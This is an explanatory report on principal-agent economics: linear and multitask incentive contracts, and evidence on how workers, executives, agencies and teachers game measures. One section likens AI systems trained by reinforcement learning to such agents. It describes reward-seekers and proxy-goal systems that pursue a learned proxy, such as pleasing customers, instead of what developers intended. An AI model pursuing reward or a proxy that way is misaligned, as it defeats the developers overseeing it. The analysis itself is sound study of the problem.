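# Pay-driven, mission-driven and metric-driven agents: what principal-agent economics suggests about AI systems

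## What is the principal-agent problem, and why do an agent's motives matter?

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who has interests of their own and whose conduct or knowledge the principal cannot fully observe. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives as examples an employee working for a manager, a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board. Economists usually ask what pay rule would lead the agent to act as the principal wishes, and at what cost. The answer depends a good deal on what the agent cares about. Developers of AI systems face a related difficulty because they train a system by scoring what it does and cannot tell from the scores alone what it has come to aim at.

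### Hidden action and hidden type

A household that hires a repairman for its boiler can see whether the boiler runs afterwards, and for how long, but not how carefully he worked. It can't reliably judge his care from the result, because how long the boiler runs may also depend on its age and condition. Economists call this hidden action. Luck is essential to the problem because, as Arrow (1984) pointed out in *The Economics of Agency*, the principal could work out the agent's action from the outcome if nothing else affected it.

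When the household picks a repairman from the listings, it also does not know whether he is skilled or conscientious. This is hidden type, a fact about the agent that was true before he met the principal and that he knows better than the principal does. Arrow treats it as a kind of hidden information. His example is life insurance, where people with a high chance of dying young often know this better than the company does, and buy more cover at any given price. The older names for the two problems, moral hazard and adverse selection, come from the insurance trade, and Arrow thought they really fitted only special cases.

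An agent's motives are part of their type. A household cannot see whether a repairman takes pride in a lasting repair or only wants to get paid and leave, and a pay scheme that works on one kind of repairman may not work on the other.

### The linear contract

The standard form of the hidden-action model goes back to Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability* (the same economist; his early papers print the name without the umlaut). One of his examples also involves a repairman, whose effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run before it breaks down. The agent chooses his effort privately. The principal sees only the outcome, so pay can depend only on the outcome, and she looks for the best pay rule that meets two conditions:

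- The incentive constraint: given the pay rule, the effort that the principal is counting on must be the effort that the agent finds best for himself.
- The participation constraint: the agent must expect to do at least as well under the contract as he would elsewhere, or he will not sign.

If the agent did not mind risk, an easy solution would be for him to pay the principal a fixed fee and keep the whole value of what he produces. This is sometimes called "selling the firm to the agent" (Carroll, 2021, *Contract Theory*). He would choose how much effort to make efficiently, because he would bear its full burden and receive all its benefits. But most people do mind risk, and many could not cover the losses of a bad year. Pay tied to a noisy measure depends partly on luck, and an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it. The principal therefore has to balance giving the agent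 stronger incentives against protecting him from risk.

A linear contract shows the trade-off most simply:

pay = a + b × measure

Here a is a fixed wage and b is the incentive strength, which is how much pay rises for each one-unit rise in the measure. A plain salary has b = 0, and a ten per cent commission on sales has b = 0.1.

Suppose that the measure equals the agent's effort e plus luck, where luck averages zero and has variance s². Suppose also that effort costs the agent c·e²/2 in money terms, so that each further unit is more tiresome than the last, and let r stand for his dislike of risk. On the model's usual assumptions about utility, the contract is then worth this much to him:

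a + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·s²/2

The last term is the risk premium, the sum he would give up to be rid of the gamble. He adds effort until one more unit costs him as much as it pays, which happens when c·e = b, so that e = b/c. That equation is the incentive constraint in its simplest form. The principal, who values each unit of effort at 1, keeps (1 − b)·e − a on average. Since the fixed wage a only moves money from one side to the other, she can set it just high enough to satisfy the participation constraint, and choose b to make the joint gain, e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·s²/2, as large as possible. Substituting e = b/c and maximizing gives the single-task result, which Holmström derives in his lecture for a more general cost function:

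b = 1/(1 + r·c·s²)

When r, c and s² all equal 1, the best b is 0.5. The agent keeps half of every extra unit and works half as hard as he would if he kept all of it, and the joint gain is 0.25. Doubling b to 1 would double his effort, but the joint gain would fall to zero because the cost of the effort and the risk premium would together equal the whole output. In this example, a full commission is no better than a flat salary under which he does nothing. If the measure is noisier and s² is 3, the best b drops to 0.25. If the measure is perfect, the best b rises to 1.

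Holmstrom proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides. This is one reason employers are eager to measure performance. But the proof concerns a single kind of effort, and its conclusion is much less secure when a job has several parts and only some of them can be measured.

A bonus for reaching a target looks as simple as pay that rises in a straight line with results, and in the basic model something like a target does better. The economist James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that if luck follows a bell curve and there is no limit on how harsh a punishment can be, the principal can come as close as she likes to the ideal outcome. She pays a flat wage and severely punishes only results so poor that a diligent agent would almost never produce them. Holmström calls the example "extremely unrealistic" and attributes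 the problem to how little the agent can do in it, since he makes one choice and then waits.

A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target may delay a sale until the next month if she has already reached the target or has no hope of reaching it. Under a fixed-rate commission, the next sale always earns her the same amount, so she has no reason to delay it. Linear pay of this kind is therefore a defence against agents who respond to the letter of a scheme. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, gave conditions under which a linear rule is the best one available. In their model, the agent adjusts her effort as results come in, and her attitude to risk does not change with her wealth. They attributed the result in part to the many ways an agent can exploit a complicated scheme. Carroll showed that no contract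 does better than a linear one for a principal who knows only some of the actions open to the agent and wants the highest payoff she can be certain of.

### Agents who want more than money

The agent described so far wants money and dislikes effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to the prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, describes the people in most of these models as "rational and selfish materialists". It adds that many results still hold when agents are less selfish or have non-material motives.

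The assumption that an agent does nothing without incentive pay is partly a convenience. In a note to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain that models with one task typically make this assumption because the work people would do unprompted doesn't affect the best contract, not because people hate even small amounts of work. They suppose instead that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and needs an incentive only beyond it. That unprompted work matters once a job has several tasks.

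Medicine is hard to explain if agents respond only to material incentives. A patient cannot check whether a doctor is being as diligent as possible, and the outcome is uncertain, so their relationship fits the principal-agent model almost perfectly. Yet, as Arrow observed, doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient gets better. Malpractice suits provide a little of the missing incentive. Arrow pointed to professional ethics for the rest, which doctors internalize during their education and which reputation and formal punishment help enforce.

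Motivation is usually divided into extrinsic and intrinsic. Extrinsic motivation comes from outside the work, for example from pay, promotion or the wish to avoid a penalty. Intrinsic motivation comes from the work itself or from what it achieves. A doctor who wants her patients to live and also wants her fee has both kinds.

A model by Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, makes it possible to put both kinds into one equation. An agent works on a project that either succeeds or fails, and his effort is the probability of success. He receives a bonus b if it succeeds. If he believes in what the organization is doing, success is also worth something to him apart from the money; call that amount m. With an effort cost of e²/2, the incentive constraint becomes

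e = b + m

A worker moved solely by money has m = 0, so only the bonus motivates effort. If a worker believes in the mission, each unit of m replaces a unit of bonus. When the agent has poor alternatives elsewhere and the principal values success at V, the best bonus is half of V − m, or zero if the agent values success more than the principal does. If V is 0.6, an agent with m = 0 gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds with probability 0.3, while an agent with m = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.4. The organization succeeds more often with a smaller bonus, which helps explain why charities and public services look for people who share their aims.

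Two features of the model limit what we can conclude from it. First, Besley and Ghatak treat m as fixed whatever the pay, but some economists and psychologists think that pay can weaken such motives. Second, m depends on whose mission it is. An agent can care about the work without sharing the principal's mission, as committed doctors disagree about the right treatment and committed teachers about the right curriculum. In the model, an agent whose mission differs from the principal's gets less out of the project's success and works less hard for the same bonus.

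### Three workers in one call centre

A worker can also become attached to the measure itself. For example, the owners of a call centre may want callers' problems solved at a reasonable cost. No manager can listen to every call, but the phone system logs how long each one lasts, so the company pays a bonus for a short average call time.

A pay-driven agent works only for what the contract pays. She keeps her calls short because short calls earn the bonus, and if the company drops the bonus, she stops trying to keep them short.

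A mission-driven agent cares about the outcome of the work, in this case whether the caller's problem gets solved. He is glad to get the bonus, but he will stay on the line for forty minutes if the problem needs it, even if that loses him money.

A metric-internalizing agent has come to treat the performance measure as the goal. She believes a short call is a good call, so she keeps cutting calls short even after the bonus ends, and she thinks she is doing the job well.

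Most real workers have a mix of these motives, but the pure cases show why a principal should want to know what motivates an agent. While the bonus is in force, the pay-driven worker and the one who has internalized the metric may produce the same call log. Their behaviour differs only once the company changes the contract, which is when a manager most needs to predict it.

In the single-task model, mission-driven and metric-driven workers behave the same way. The measure is effort plus luck, so a worker who cares about the real output and one who cares just as much about the measure choose the same effort, and both need a smaller bonus than a worker who cares about neither. The first two behave differently only if the job offers a way to improve the measure without helping the caller, such as transferring every difficult case to another department.

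### Reward in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. When the system acts, for example by answering a customer's question, a scoring procedure chosen by the developers assigns the action a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal parameters so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely in similar situations. After many rounds, the system tends to behave in ways that score well. The system is not given the reward to keep or spend, and the procedure does not determine what, if anything, the system is aiming at when it behaves this way.

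In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare specifying an AI agent's reward to a familiar problem in economics. A designer can never specify a reward that captures everything she wants, just as a principal can never write a contract that covers everything. They conclude that although AI agents are optimizers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

Two kinds of AI system matter most for the comparison with workers. A reward-seeker pursues the reward its training process assigns, as an end. A proxy-goal agent pursues something that was correlated with reward in training, rather than reward itself. For example, developers might train a customer-service system on customers' ratings, then replace the ratings with an expert's audit. If the system is a reward-seeker, it will do whatever satisfies the audit once it learns of the change. If it is a proxy-goal agent, it may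 have learned the goal of making customers sound pleased, because pleased customers gave high ratings. It will then keep trying to please customers when no rating follows, and after the audit replaces the ratings, until further training changes the goal.

The reward-seeker resembles the call centre's pay-driven worker, whose conduct follows the contract. The proxy-goal agent is more like the metric-internalizing worker, or the mission-driven one if its goal is close to what its developers wanted. Economists and organizational researchers have studied for decades how people with these different motives respond to changes in pay and supervision. The similar definitions don't establish that AI systems behave like these workers, but if they do respond in similar ways, some of this research should help the people who train and monitor them.

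Machine-learning researchers also use the term "intrinsic motivation", but they usually mean a curiosity bonus. Programmers give a system this extra reward for reaching situations that are new to it or that it failed to predict, so that it explores more widely. A system trained on such a bonus is still trained on reward. For both workers and AI systems, this report uses the term as economists do, to mean what an agent cares about apart from anything the principal pays.

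## What happens when only part of a job can be measured?

Most jobs have several parts, and an employer can usually measure some far better than others. A school can test whether pupils have learned arithmetic, but it has no easy way to test whether they have become more curious. Holmstrom and Milgrom introduced their 1991 model with a dispute of the time over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought teachers would cut back on whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking or pupils' writing and speaking, and that a fixed salary would do less damage. The single-task model can't settle this dispute, because its agent decides only how hard to work. With two tasks, pay also affects how the agent divides his attention between them.

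### Why the best contract may be a flat wage

Suppose a teacher spends e1 hours a week on basic skills and e2 hours on higher-order thinking, and an hour of one tires her as much as an hour of the other. The burden on her then depends only on the total, e1 + e2. Suppose also that she likes teaching enough to do thirty hours a week without a bonus, and that only the hours beyond thirty are a burden. The school could pay her b1 for each hour's worth of results in basic skills and b2 for each hour's worth in higher-order thinking.

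Because the hours are equally tiring, the teacher spends each one on whichever task pays more. If b1 is even slightly higher than b2, she teaches only basic skills. A school that wants both kinds of teaching therefore has to set b1 equal to b2. But the school has no test of higher-order thinking, so b2 is zero, and b1 has to be zero too. On a flat salary, the teacher still works her thirty hours, and she is willing to divide them as the school asks because she has no preference between the tasks.

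This argument holds however accurate the basic-skills test is. It also holds if the teacher doesn't mind risk, although dislike of risk was the only reason for weak incentives in the single-task model. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the point with a building contractor who is indifferent to risk. A homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to her if he neglects those entirely. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, would lead him to focus only on speed, so the best contract is a fixed fee.

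Building delays are common and can be very disruptive, and they offer this to explain why contracts for home remodelling still rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial construction is more standardized, so the buyer can specify the quality she wants and check it. They concede that the pattern could also plausibly arise because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would nullify a deadline.

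The extreme result, in which a tiny bonus wipes out the unpaid task, comes from assuming that hours on the two tasks are perfectly interchangeable. Real teachers probably tire of drilling and would do some of the other work for a change. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula allows for this. Let v1 and v2 be what one more unit of each task is worth to the principal, and let k be the amount of e2 that the agent gives up for each extra unit of e1. If the principal can measure only e1, the best incentive strength is

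b = (v1 − k·v2) / (1 + r·c·s²)

As before, r is the agent's dislike of risk and s² is the noise in the measure, but c is now how quickly extra e1 becomes more tiring once the agent has adjusted e2 to make room for it. When k is zero and v1 is 1, the formula reduces to the single-task one. When k is positive, the principal must subtract the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaces.

The value of k can also be negative, as when preparing a lesson in basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning. A bonus for basic skills then produces more of both, and the principal should pay a larger one. The formula depends on how the tasks interact in the agent's effort, not on whether the two results are worth more to the principal together than apart.

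If k·v2 is greater than v1, the formula gives a negative b, which would mean fining teachers for good test results. A teacher could avoid the fine by letting the scores drop, which would take no effort and help no one else. If agents can do that, the principal can do no better than a flat wage.

### One contract, two kinds of worker

A numerical example shows how much depends on what the agent cares about. A unit of e1 is worth 1 to the principal and a unit of e2 is worth 3. The contract pays b for each unit of e1 and nothing for e2. The agent's cost of effort is

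½(e1² + e2²) + ½·e1·e2

The second term makes the tasks compete, because the more the agent does of one, the more tiring the other becomes.

Consider first an agent who gets 0.5 of satisfaction from each unit of either task, on top of any pay. He is mission-driven to a modest degree, although he cares equally about two tasks that the principal values very differently. He adds effort to each task until the last unit costs him as much as it gives him:

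e1 + ½·e2 = b + 0.5

e2 + ½·e1 = 0.5

For b up to 0.5, where e2 reaches zero, solving the two equations gives e1 = (1 + 4b)/3 and e2 = (1 − 2b)/3. A purely pay-driven agent does no e2 because he isn't paid for it, so his e1 = b.

| b | Agent who cares about both tasks: e1 | e2 | Value to principal | Pay-driven agent: e1 | e2 | Value to principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
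| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

As b rises from 0 to 0.5, the first agent's measured output triples, while the value of his work falls by a quarter. A manager who could see only e1 would think the bonus a success. The agent still cares about the second task, which gives him 0.5 a unit as before, but the bonus has made the first task more attractive. Each extra unit of e1 displaces half a unit of e2, so the principal gains 1 from the first task and loses 1.5 from the second.

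Once e2 has fallen to zero, a larger bonus can't displace any more of it, so it raises the value of his work. That value returns to 1.33 when b is about 0.83. But he now does none of the task that matters most, and the cost of his effort is 0.89 instead of 0.17, so the principal would have been better off leaving him on a flat wage.

A pay-driven agent does nothing for a flat wage, so any bonus for measured work is an improvement. He was never going to do the unmeasured task, so the bonus does no harm there. But the same contract harms the work of a mission-driven agent. The principal can't tell which agent she has by checking whether measured output rises after she introduces the bonus, because it rises with both.

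She may well have to offer the same contract to a mixed workforce. In this example, raising b within the range 0 to 0.5 increases the total value of the work only if more than 40 per cent of the workers are purely pay-driven. That figure depends on the numbers chosen here, but every mixed workforce has a threshold if the bonus helps with one kind of worker and hurts with the other.

### A precise measure of the wrong thing

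The measure in the example has no noise, but the bonus still does damage. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows more generally that when pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, the contract will usually fail to produce the ideal effort, even if the agent does not mind risk. In the single-task model, the principal could solve the incentive problem by selling such an agent the firm, but that isn't possible if no one can measure the full value of his work well enough to hand it over to him.

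A measure's usefulness depends on whether the actions that raise it also raise value, and in the same proportions. In a simpler version of the example, the values are still 1 and 3, but the tasks no longer compete, so the cost is only ½(e1² + e2²), and the agent is purely pay-driven. If the principal could pay for value directly, the agent would choose e1 = 1 and e2 = 3, and the joint gain, which is value minus cost, would be 5.

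Suppose she can measure e1 perfectly but cannot measure e2. The best b is 1, the agent does one unit of e1 and no e2, and the joint gain is 0.5, a tenth of what was possible. Now suppose her measure is e1 + e2 instead, which counts both tasks but wrongly gives them equal weight. The best b is 2, the agent does two units of each, and the joint gain is 4.

The principal can change how much the agent does by changing b, but the measure determines how the agent divides that effort among tasks. If we draw the weights in the measure and the weights in true value as two arrows, the best contract achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the square of the cosine of the angle between them. That share is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls to 0 at right angles, where the measure is useless for setting pay.

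A noisy combined measure can still be better than the perfect measure of e1. If r·s² equals 2, the joint gain from the combined measure drops from 4 to 2, which is still four times the gain from the perfect measure. The principal does better with the perfect measure only if r·s² exceeds 14. Employers who choose a measure because it is accurate and easy to verify may therefore be choosing for the wrong reasons.

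In Baker's own model, the agent misdirects effort across circumstances rather than across tasks. He knows more than the principal about when effort is worth making, but a poor measure leads him to make it at the wrong times. A repairman paid per visit, for example, has as much reason to call on a boiler that is running well as on one that is about to fail. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that Baker's model is formally equivalent to their own, since we can treat effort in each circumstance as a separate task. Baker also applied his model to gaming, in which agents deliberately exploit the gap between what is measured and what the principal values.

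In a survey of research on incentives in firms, Prendergast (1999) noted that these models predict explicit pay for performance will be rare in complex jobs, because employers should avoid it where workers have a lot of room to shift effort between activities.

### Changing the job instead of the pay

A principal who can't reward a task can still make it more attractive by removing what competes with it. Much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is about ways to do this without changing the bonus.

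One way to handle a job that is only partly measurable is to regroup its tasks. Holmström and Milgrom imagine two identical workers and a large number of small tasks, some much easier to measure than others. In their model, the principal should never make both workers responsible for the same task. She has to pay a risk premium to each worker whose pay depends on a noisy measure, so if two workers share a task, she pays the premium twice and gets no extra work in return.

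The employer should also give all the hard-to-measure tasks to one worker and all the easy-to-measure ones to another. The worker with the easy-to-measure tasks can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything, because everything in his job counts towards his pay. The other gets weak incentives and a lighter workload. The two workers differ only in the jobs they have been given. In a school, for example, one teacher would drill basic skills for a bonus while a colleague on a salary taught reasoning.

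Some tasks can't be given to different workers. A worker who assembles a clock determines both how fast it gets done and how well, so a manager can't assign the speed to one person and the care to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model "caricatures" the way firms construct jobs, since it lets the principal group tasks however she likes.

A firm can also restrict what else an employee may do during working hours. Holmström and Milgrom assume that it is easier to ban an activity, such as personal phone calls, than to limit it to two per cent of the day. Whether a ban makes sense depends on how the firm pays the employee.

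Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the firm, and t hours of personal calls are worth 1.5·t − t²/2 to the employee. If she earns a commission of b per hour of work, she stays on the phone until a little more calling is worth only as much to her as the commission, which happens when 1.5 − t = b. A clerk on a flat salary (b = 0) makes an hour and a half of calls, which are worth 1.125 to her and lose the firm 1.5. Both do better if the firm bans the calls and pays her a little more. A salesperson with b = 0.75 makes only three-quarters of an hour of calls, which are worth about 0.84 to her and take up work worth 0.75, so the firm should allow them. With these numbers, the ban stops being worthwhile when b passes 0.5.

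Employees on strong incentives should therefore have more freedom, which fits the common observation that salespeople on commission come and go more freely than clerks do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also argue that rigid bureaucratic rules can be sensible when an organization cannot measure the work well enough to reward it. In their model, the firm may even ban the more valuable of two private activities and allow the other, because employees would otherwise spend too long on the valuable one.

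A third option is to change who owns the equipment. If a delivery company owns the van and cannot tell how carefully the driver treats it, a large bonus for deliveries will lead him to wear it out. If the driver owns the van, he pays for the wear himself, and he might be too gentle with it unless his pay for deliveries is high. So independent contractors should have stronger incentives than employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom found support for this in fast food. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their outlets at the time and franchised the rest. The two kinds of outlet were otherwise very similar, but a franchisee paid at most a tenth of sales in royalties and kept what remained, while the manager of a company-owned outlet typically had no explicit incentive pay.

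They also cite work by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, which found that makers of electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, where they found it hard to measure what each salesperson sold. This fits the theory in two ways, since an employer keeps the customers' goodwill and can stop its staff from selling other firms' products. But patterns like these only show which contracts firms choose, not whether workers move effort from one task to another when the pay changes.

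### Does quality fall when employers pay for quantity?

The most direct test is to pay workers for quantity and see what happens to quality. This is hard to run because the theory concerns quality that the employer can't observe, so the researcher must observe it without the employer or the workers thinking that anyone can.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied 126 workers at five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarm devices and GPS units. The workers did simple jobs such as packing finished products. The factories recorded each worker's hourly output, but they inspected no more than five per cent of the goods and kept no record of who had made which item. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to the worker responsible.

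Each session lasted about three days. After a period of normal work, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The others received a letter that only encouraged hard work, and then the two groups swapped. The target averaged 24 per cent above normal output, and the bonus came to roughly 40 per cent of base pay.

The bonus raised hourly output by about 16 per cent compared with the encouraging letter. The letter, which offered no money, had itself raised output by about 9 per cent. The bonus also raised the defect rate by 72 per cent. Across the sessions, each one per cent of extra output came with a rise of about 1.9 per cent in the defect rate. These figures are relative, so a 72 per cent rise would take a defect rate of 1 in 100 to about 1.7 in 100. The researchers did not calculate whether the factories gained or lost money overall, so the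 experiment confirms that workers shifted their effort but doesn't show that the bonus was a mistake.

The average also combines two very different results. In factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage, output rose by 29 per cent and the defect rate almost doubled. In factories that already paid by the piece, output rose by less than 4 per cent. The published version of the study, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), reports a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat base wage.

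The result doesn't show that piece rates are harmless for people who are used to them. The model predicts that workers already on piece rates have already sacrificed some quality, and that a further bonus will change little because they are close to their limit. Their output rose so little that, if the average relationship held for them too, their defect rate would have gone up by only about 7 per cent, which a study of this size could easily miss. The two groups of workers were also in different factories doing different work. The managers told the researchers that the groups were much alike, but nobody had assigned the workers to their pay schemes at random.

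Most other studies have found a smaller loss of quality, or none. Hong and colleagues think this is usually because the employer could see the quality and the workers knew it. Their best evidence is an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality. A bonus for quantity did no detectable harm to quality in that experiment. In Edward Lazear's study of workers who installed car windscreens, those on the piece rate had to replace any windscreen they fitted badly at their own expense, so they had good reason to be careful even without a quality bonus.

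Chetty, Saez and Sándor showed the same thing within a single job in an experiment at an economics journal. Referees became much faster when the journal paid them to send in their reports on time. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, got no worse, but their anonymous comments to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

Some evidence points the other way. *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) found that people paid a piece rate to pack envelopes did better-quality work than those paid a flat wage. The paper's explanation is that workers rarely know how well an employer can monitor them and may take a piece rate as a sign that she can do it well. If that is right, the piece rate protected quality only because workers overestimated or at least respected the monitoring, and the effect might fade once they discovered that no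 one was checking.

Experiments in schools have had mixed results. According to Hong and colleagues' survey of the field, paying teachers in Kenya and India for their pupils' results improved those results without harming the outcomes that carried no reward. When Fryer and Holden paid American pupils for their own academic performance, low achievers did worse in other respects, but high achievers did not. Perhaps rewarded and unrewarded tasks compete less for some people than for others, which in the formula means a smaller k. This explanation is still a guess, because none of these studies measured k directly.

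The factory experiment may also offer evidence about motives. Before the bonus, the workers on flat wages took a good deal of care over products that no one could trace back to them. A purely pay-driven worker, like the second agent in the worked example, whose e2 is zero whatever the bonus, would have had no such care to withdraw. The rise in defects suggests that many of these workers had been putting effort into quality without being paid for it. However, haste alone could have caused the same rise if people make more mistakes when they work faster, even when they try just as hard to avoid them. The defect counts can't separate the two explanations.

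## How do people game the measures they are paid on?

Gaming a measure is deliberate. A factory worker who accidentally spoils some products by hurrying is not gaming the measure, and neither is an employee who does harm because he mistakes the measure for the goal.

A worker at a call centre that pays a bonus for a short average call could game the measure in three ways. She might shift work in time, putting off a long call-back until next month because this month's average is close to the target. She might choose whom to serve, transferring the hardest callers to another department. Or she might falsify the record, ringing her own line a dozen times a day and hanging up after five seconds. Economists have documented all three kinds of gaming in real jobs, usually where a threshold or deadline made people's behaviour change at a visible point.

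### Near and far from the quota

A bonus for reaching a quota can give a salesperson a reason to move sales earlier or later. Suppose she earns $3,000 if ten sales close by 31 March, and another $3,000 if ten more close by 30 June. She could persuade up to two of April's customers to sign in March, and one customer who is ready to sign in March to wait until April. Each sale she moves costs her $100 in trouble. A sale moved into the next quarter raises her chance of the June bonus by 10 percentage points, which is worth $300 to her, and a sale taken from that quarter lowers her chance by the same amount.

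| Sales due to close by 31 March | Her best move | What she gains |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Push one back | $200 |
| 8 | Pull two forward | $2,200 |
| 9 | Pull one forward | $2,600 |
| 10 | Leave them alone | $0 |
| 11 | Push one back | $200 |

With nine sales, she pulls one forward because the $3,000 bonus easily covers the $300 she loses next quarter and the $100 of trouble. With seven, she can't reach the quota even by pulling two forward, so she saves a sale for June. With eleven, she has one to spare and saves it for June too.

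The company sells the same number of machines over the six months whatever she does. If a customer wants $2,000 off to sign early, she has little reason to refuse because the money isn't hers, and the company loses that as well. Under a flat commission, the $100 of trouble would be enough to stop her.

The bonus also affects how hard she works. With nine sales, she might find a tenth customer, which is what the company hoped for. Her March figures would look the same as if she had pulled a sale forward from April, but only pulling a sale forward would lower her April figures.

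### Moving sales and profits between periods

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, looked for this pattern in American data from 1985 to 1992. Companies end their financial years in different months, so he could separate the effect of the deadline from seasonal effects such as Christmas. Manufacturers sold more at the end of their financial year than in the middle, and less at the beginning. The rise and fall were similar in size, so much of the extra business seems only to have moved from one financial year to another. But Oyer had figures only for whole firms and could not see their pay contracts, so he had to infer that salespeople's and executives' incentives were responsible.

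Evidence from a single company can be more direct. Enterprise software consists of large, expensive systems that can take years to sell. Kwak, who had worked in the industry, thought the commission plan was just about the most important thing in a salesperson's life (*The Cost of Comp Plans*, 2014). Some vendors use an accelerating commission, whose rate rises with the salesperson's total sales for the quarter.

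Suppose the commission rate is 2 per cent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on everything above it. Two $1 million deals in separate quarters earn the salesperson $40,000. If he gives the second customer 10 per cent off to sign in the same quarter as the first, he earns $20,000 on the first deal and $90,000 on the second, or $70,000 more in total. The company has made the same two sales but lost $100,000 on the price and paid the extra $70,000 in commission.

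Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading vendor timed deals to take advantage of their accelerating commission rate, and agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would pay them more. He estimated that the mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. He also checked whether the vendor was deliberately charging some customers less than others, but this did not explain the result.

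Sales managers often have quotas of their own, which gives them a reason to distort decisions about their staff. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) studied 244 firms and estimated that managers' interest in meeting these quotas explained 13 to 15 per cent of the cases in which they kept a poor performer or lowered that person's quota. A manager who is just short of her target presumably prefers keeping a weak salesperson until the deadline to leaving the position vacant.

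Executives can shift reported profit from one year to another without changing when sales are made. A company's reported profit is its cash flow plus accruals, which are accounting adjustments for the timing of income and costs. Executives have some choice over these adjustments, such as how quickly to write off the cost of a machine.

Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, argued that whether executives report profit now or save it for later should depend on their bonus plan. Standard Oil of California's 1980 plan set aside 2 per cent of the company's income above 6 per cent of its capital, so there was no bonus below that floor. Some companies' plans also had a cap. An executive between the floor and the cap gains by reporting more profit now. If he has no hope of reaching the floor, or has already passed the cap, extra profit this year adds nothing to his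 bonus, so he does better to save it for next year. Making a bad year look worse for this purpose is known as "taking a bath".

Healy tested the idea on the plans of 94 large American companies, covering 1,527 company-years. As predicted, changes in inventory raised profit in 80 per cent of the company-years in which neither limit applied, but in only 59 per cent of those below the floor and 69 per cent of those above the cap.

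Healy acknowledged that part of this result could arise without manipulation, because a company whose accruals happen to be low is more likely to end up below the floor. For the cap, he also compared companies with similar cash flows. In nine out of ten comparisons, companies that had passed a cap had lower accruals than companies whose plans had no cap. However, formal changes in accounting methods did not follow this pattern.

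According to *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, Holthausen and colleagues tried in 1995 to replicate Healy's findings and could not replicate all of them. In the same year, Gaver and colleagues found that managers smoothed profits between good and bad years instead of taking a bath. The evidence that bonus plans make executives worsen a bad year is therefore much weaker than the evidence on software sales.

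Public agencies have also gamed deadlines. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a US federal programme that began in the 1980s, local training agencies earned awards based partly on how many trainees had a job on the day they formally left the programme. Agencies could choose that day, within limits, and Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke showed in 2004 that they used this freedom to increase their awards. An agency could release a trainee as soon as he found work and keep an unemployed one enrolled in the hope that he would find some. If it was going to miss its target anyway, or had already met it comfortably, it could release its unemployed trainees then, when doing so would least affect its award. Courty and Marschke also found that the gaming worsened the results of the training itself.

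The federal government later switched to measuring employment about three months after trainees left, so agencies could no longer improve their figures just by picking a good day to release someone. But the new measure still gave them no reason to care what happened to trainees after the three-month check.

### Choosing whom to serve

A training agency can also raise its employment rate by enrolling people who would probably have found work without it, which is often called cream-skimming. The practice can leave out the people who need the training most, even though every job the agency reports is real.

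Schools usually can't choose their pupils so freely, but teachers can choose which pupils to help. Suppose a school's rating depends on how many pupils score at least 60, and a few hours of tutoring raise a pupil's score by five points. Tutoring a child who would have scored 57 gives the school another pass. Tutoring a child who would have scored 35 or 80 doesn't change the number of passes.

In a 2010 study, Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked at Chicago's schools after two reforms made test scores more important, one in the district in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. They found that reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range. The least advantaged pupils did no better than before, and the evidence for the most advanced was mixed. We would expect this if teachers concentrated on the children near the pass mark.

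Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the public wanted from the schools. The pupils in the middle did score higher, and nobody had to cheat. If the aim was to raise as many children as possible above a minimum standard, the teachers were serving it. But the name of the federal law implied that the aim was to help every child, and in that case the teachers had found a way to improve the measure without meeting the aim.

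### Falsifying the record

Some of Chicago's teachers went further and altered their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) examined the answers that every pupil in grades 3 to 7 gave on the district's annual test from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classrooms in which scores jumped one year and then rose very little, or fell, the next. They also looked for strange patterns, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a long run of questions, or pupils getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

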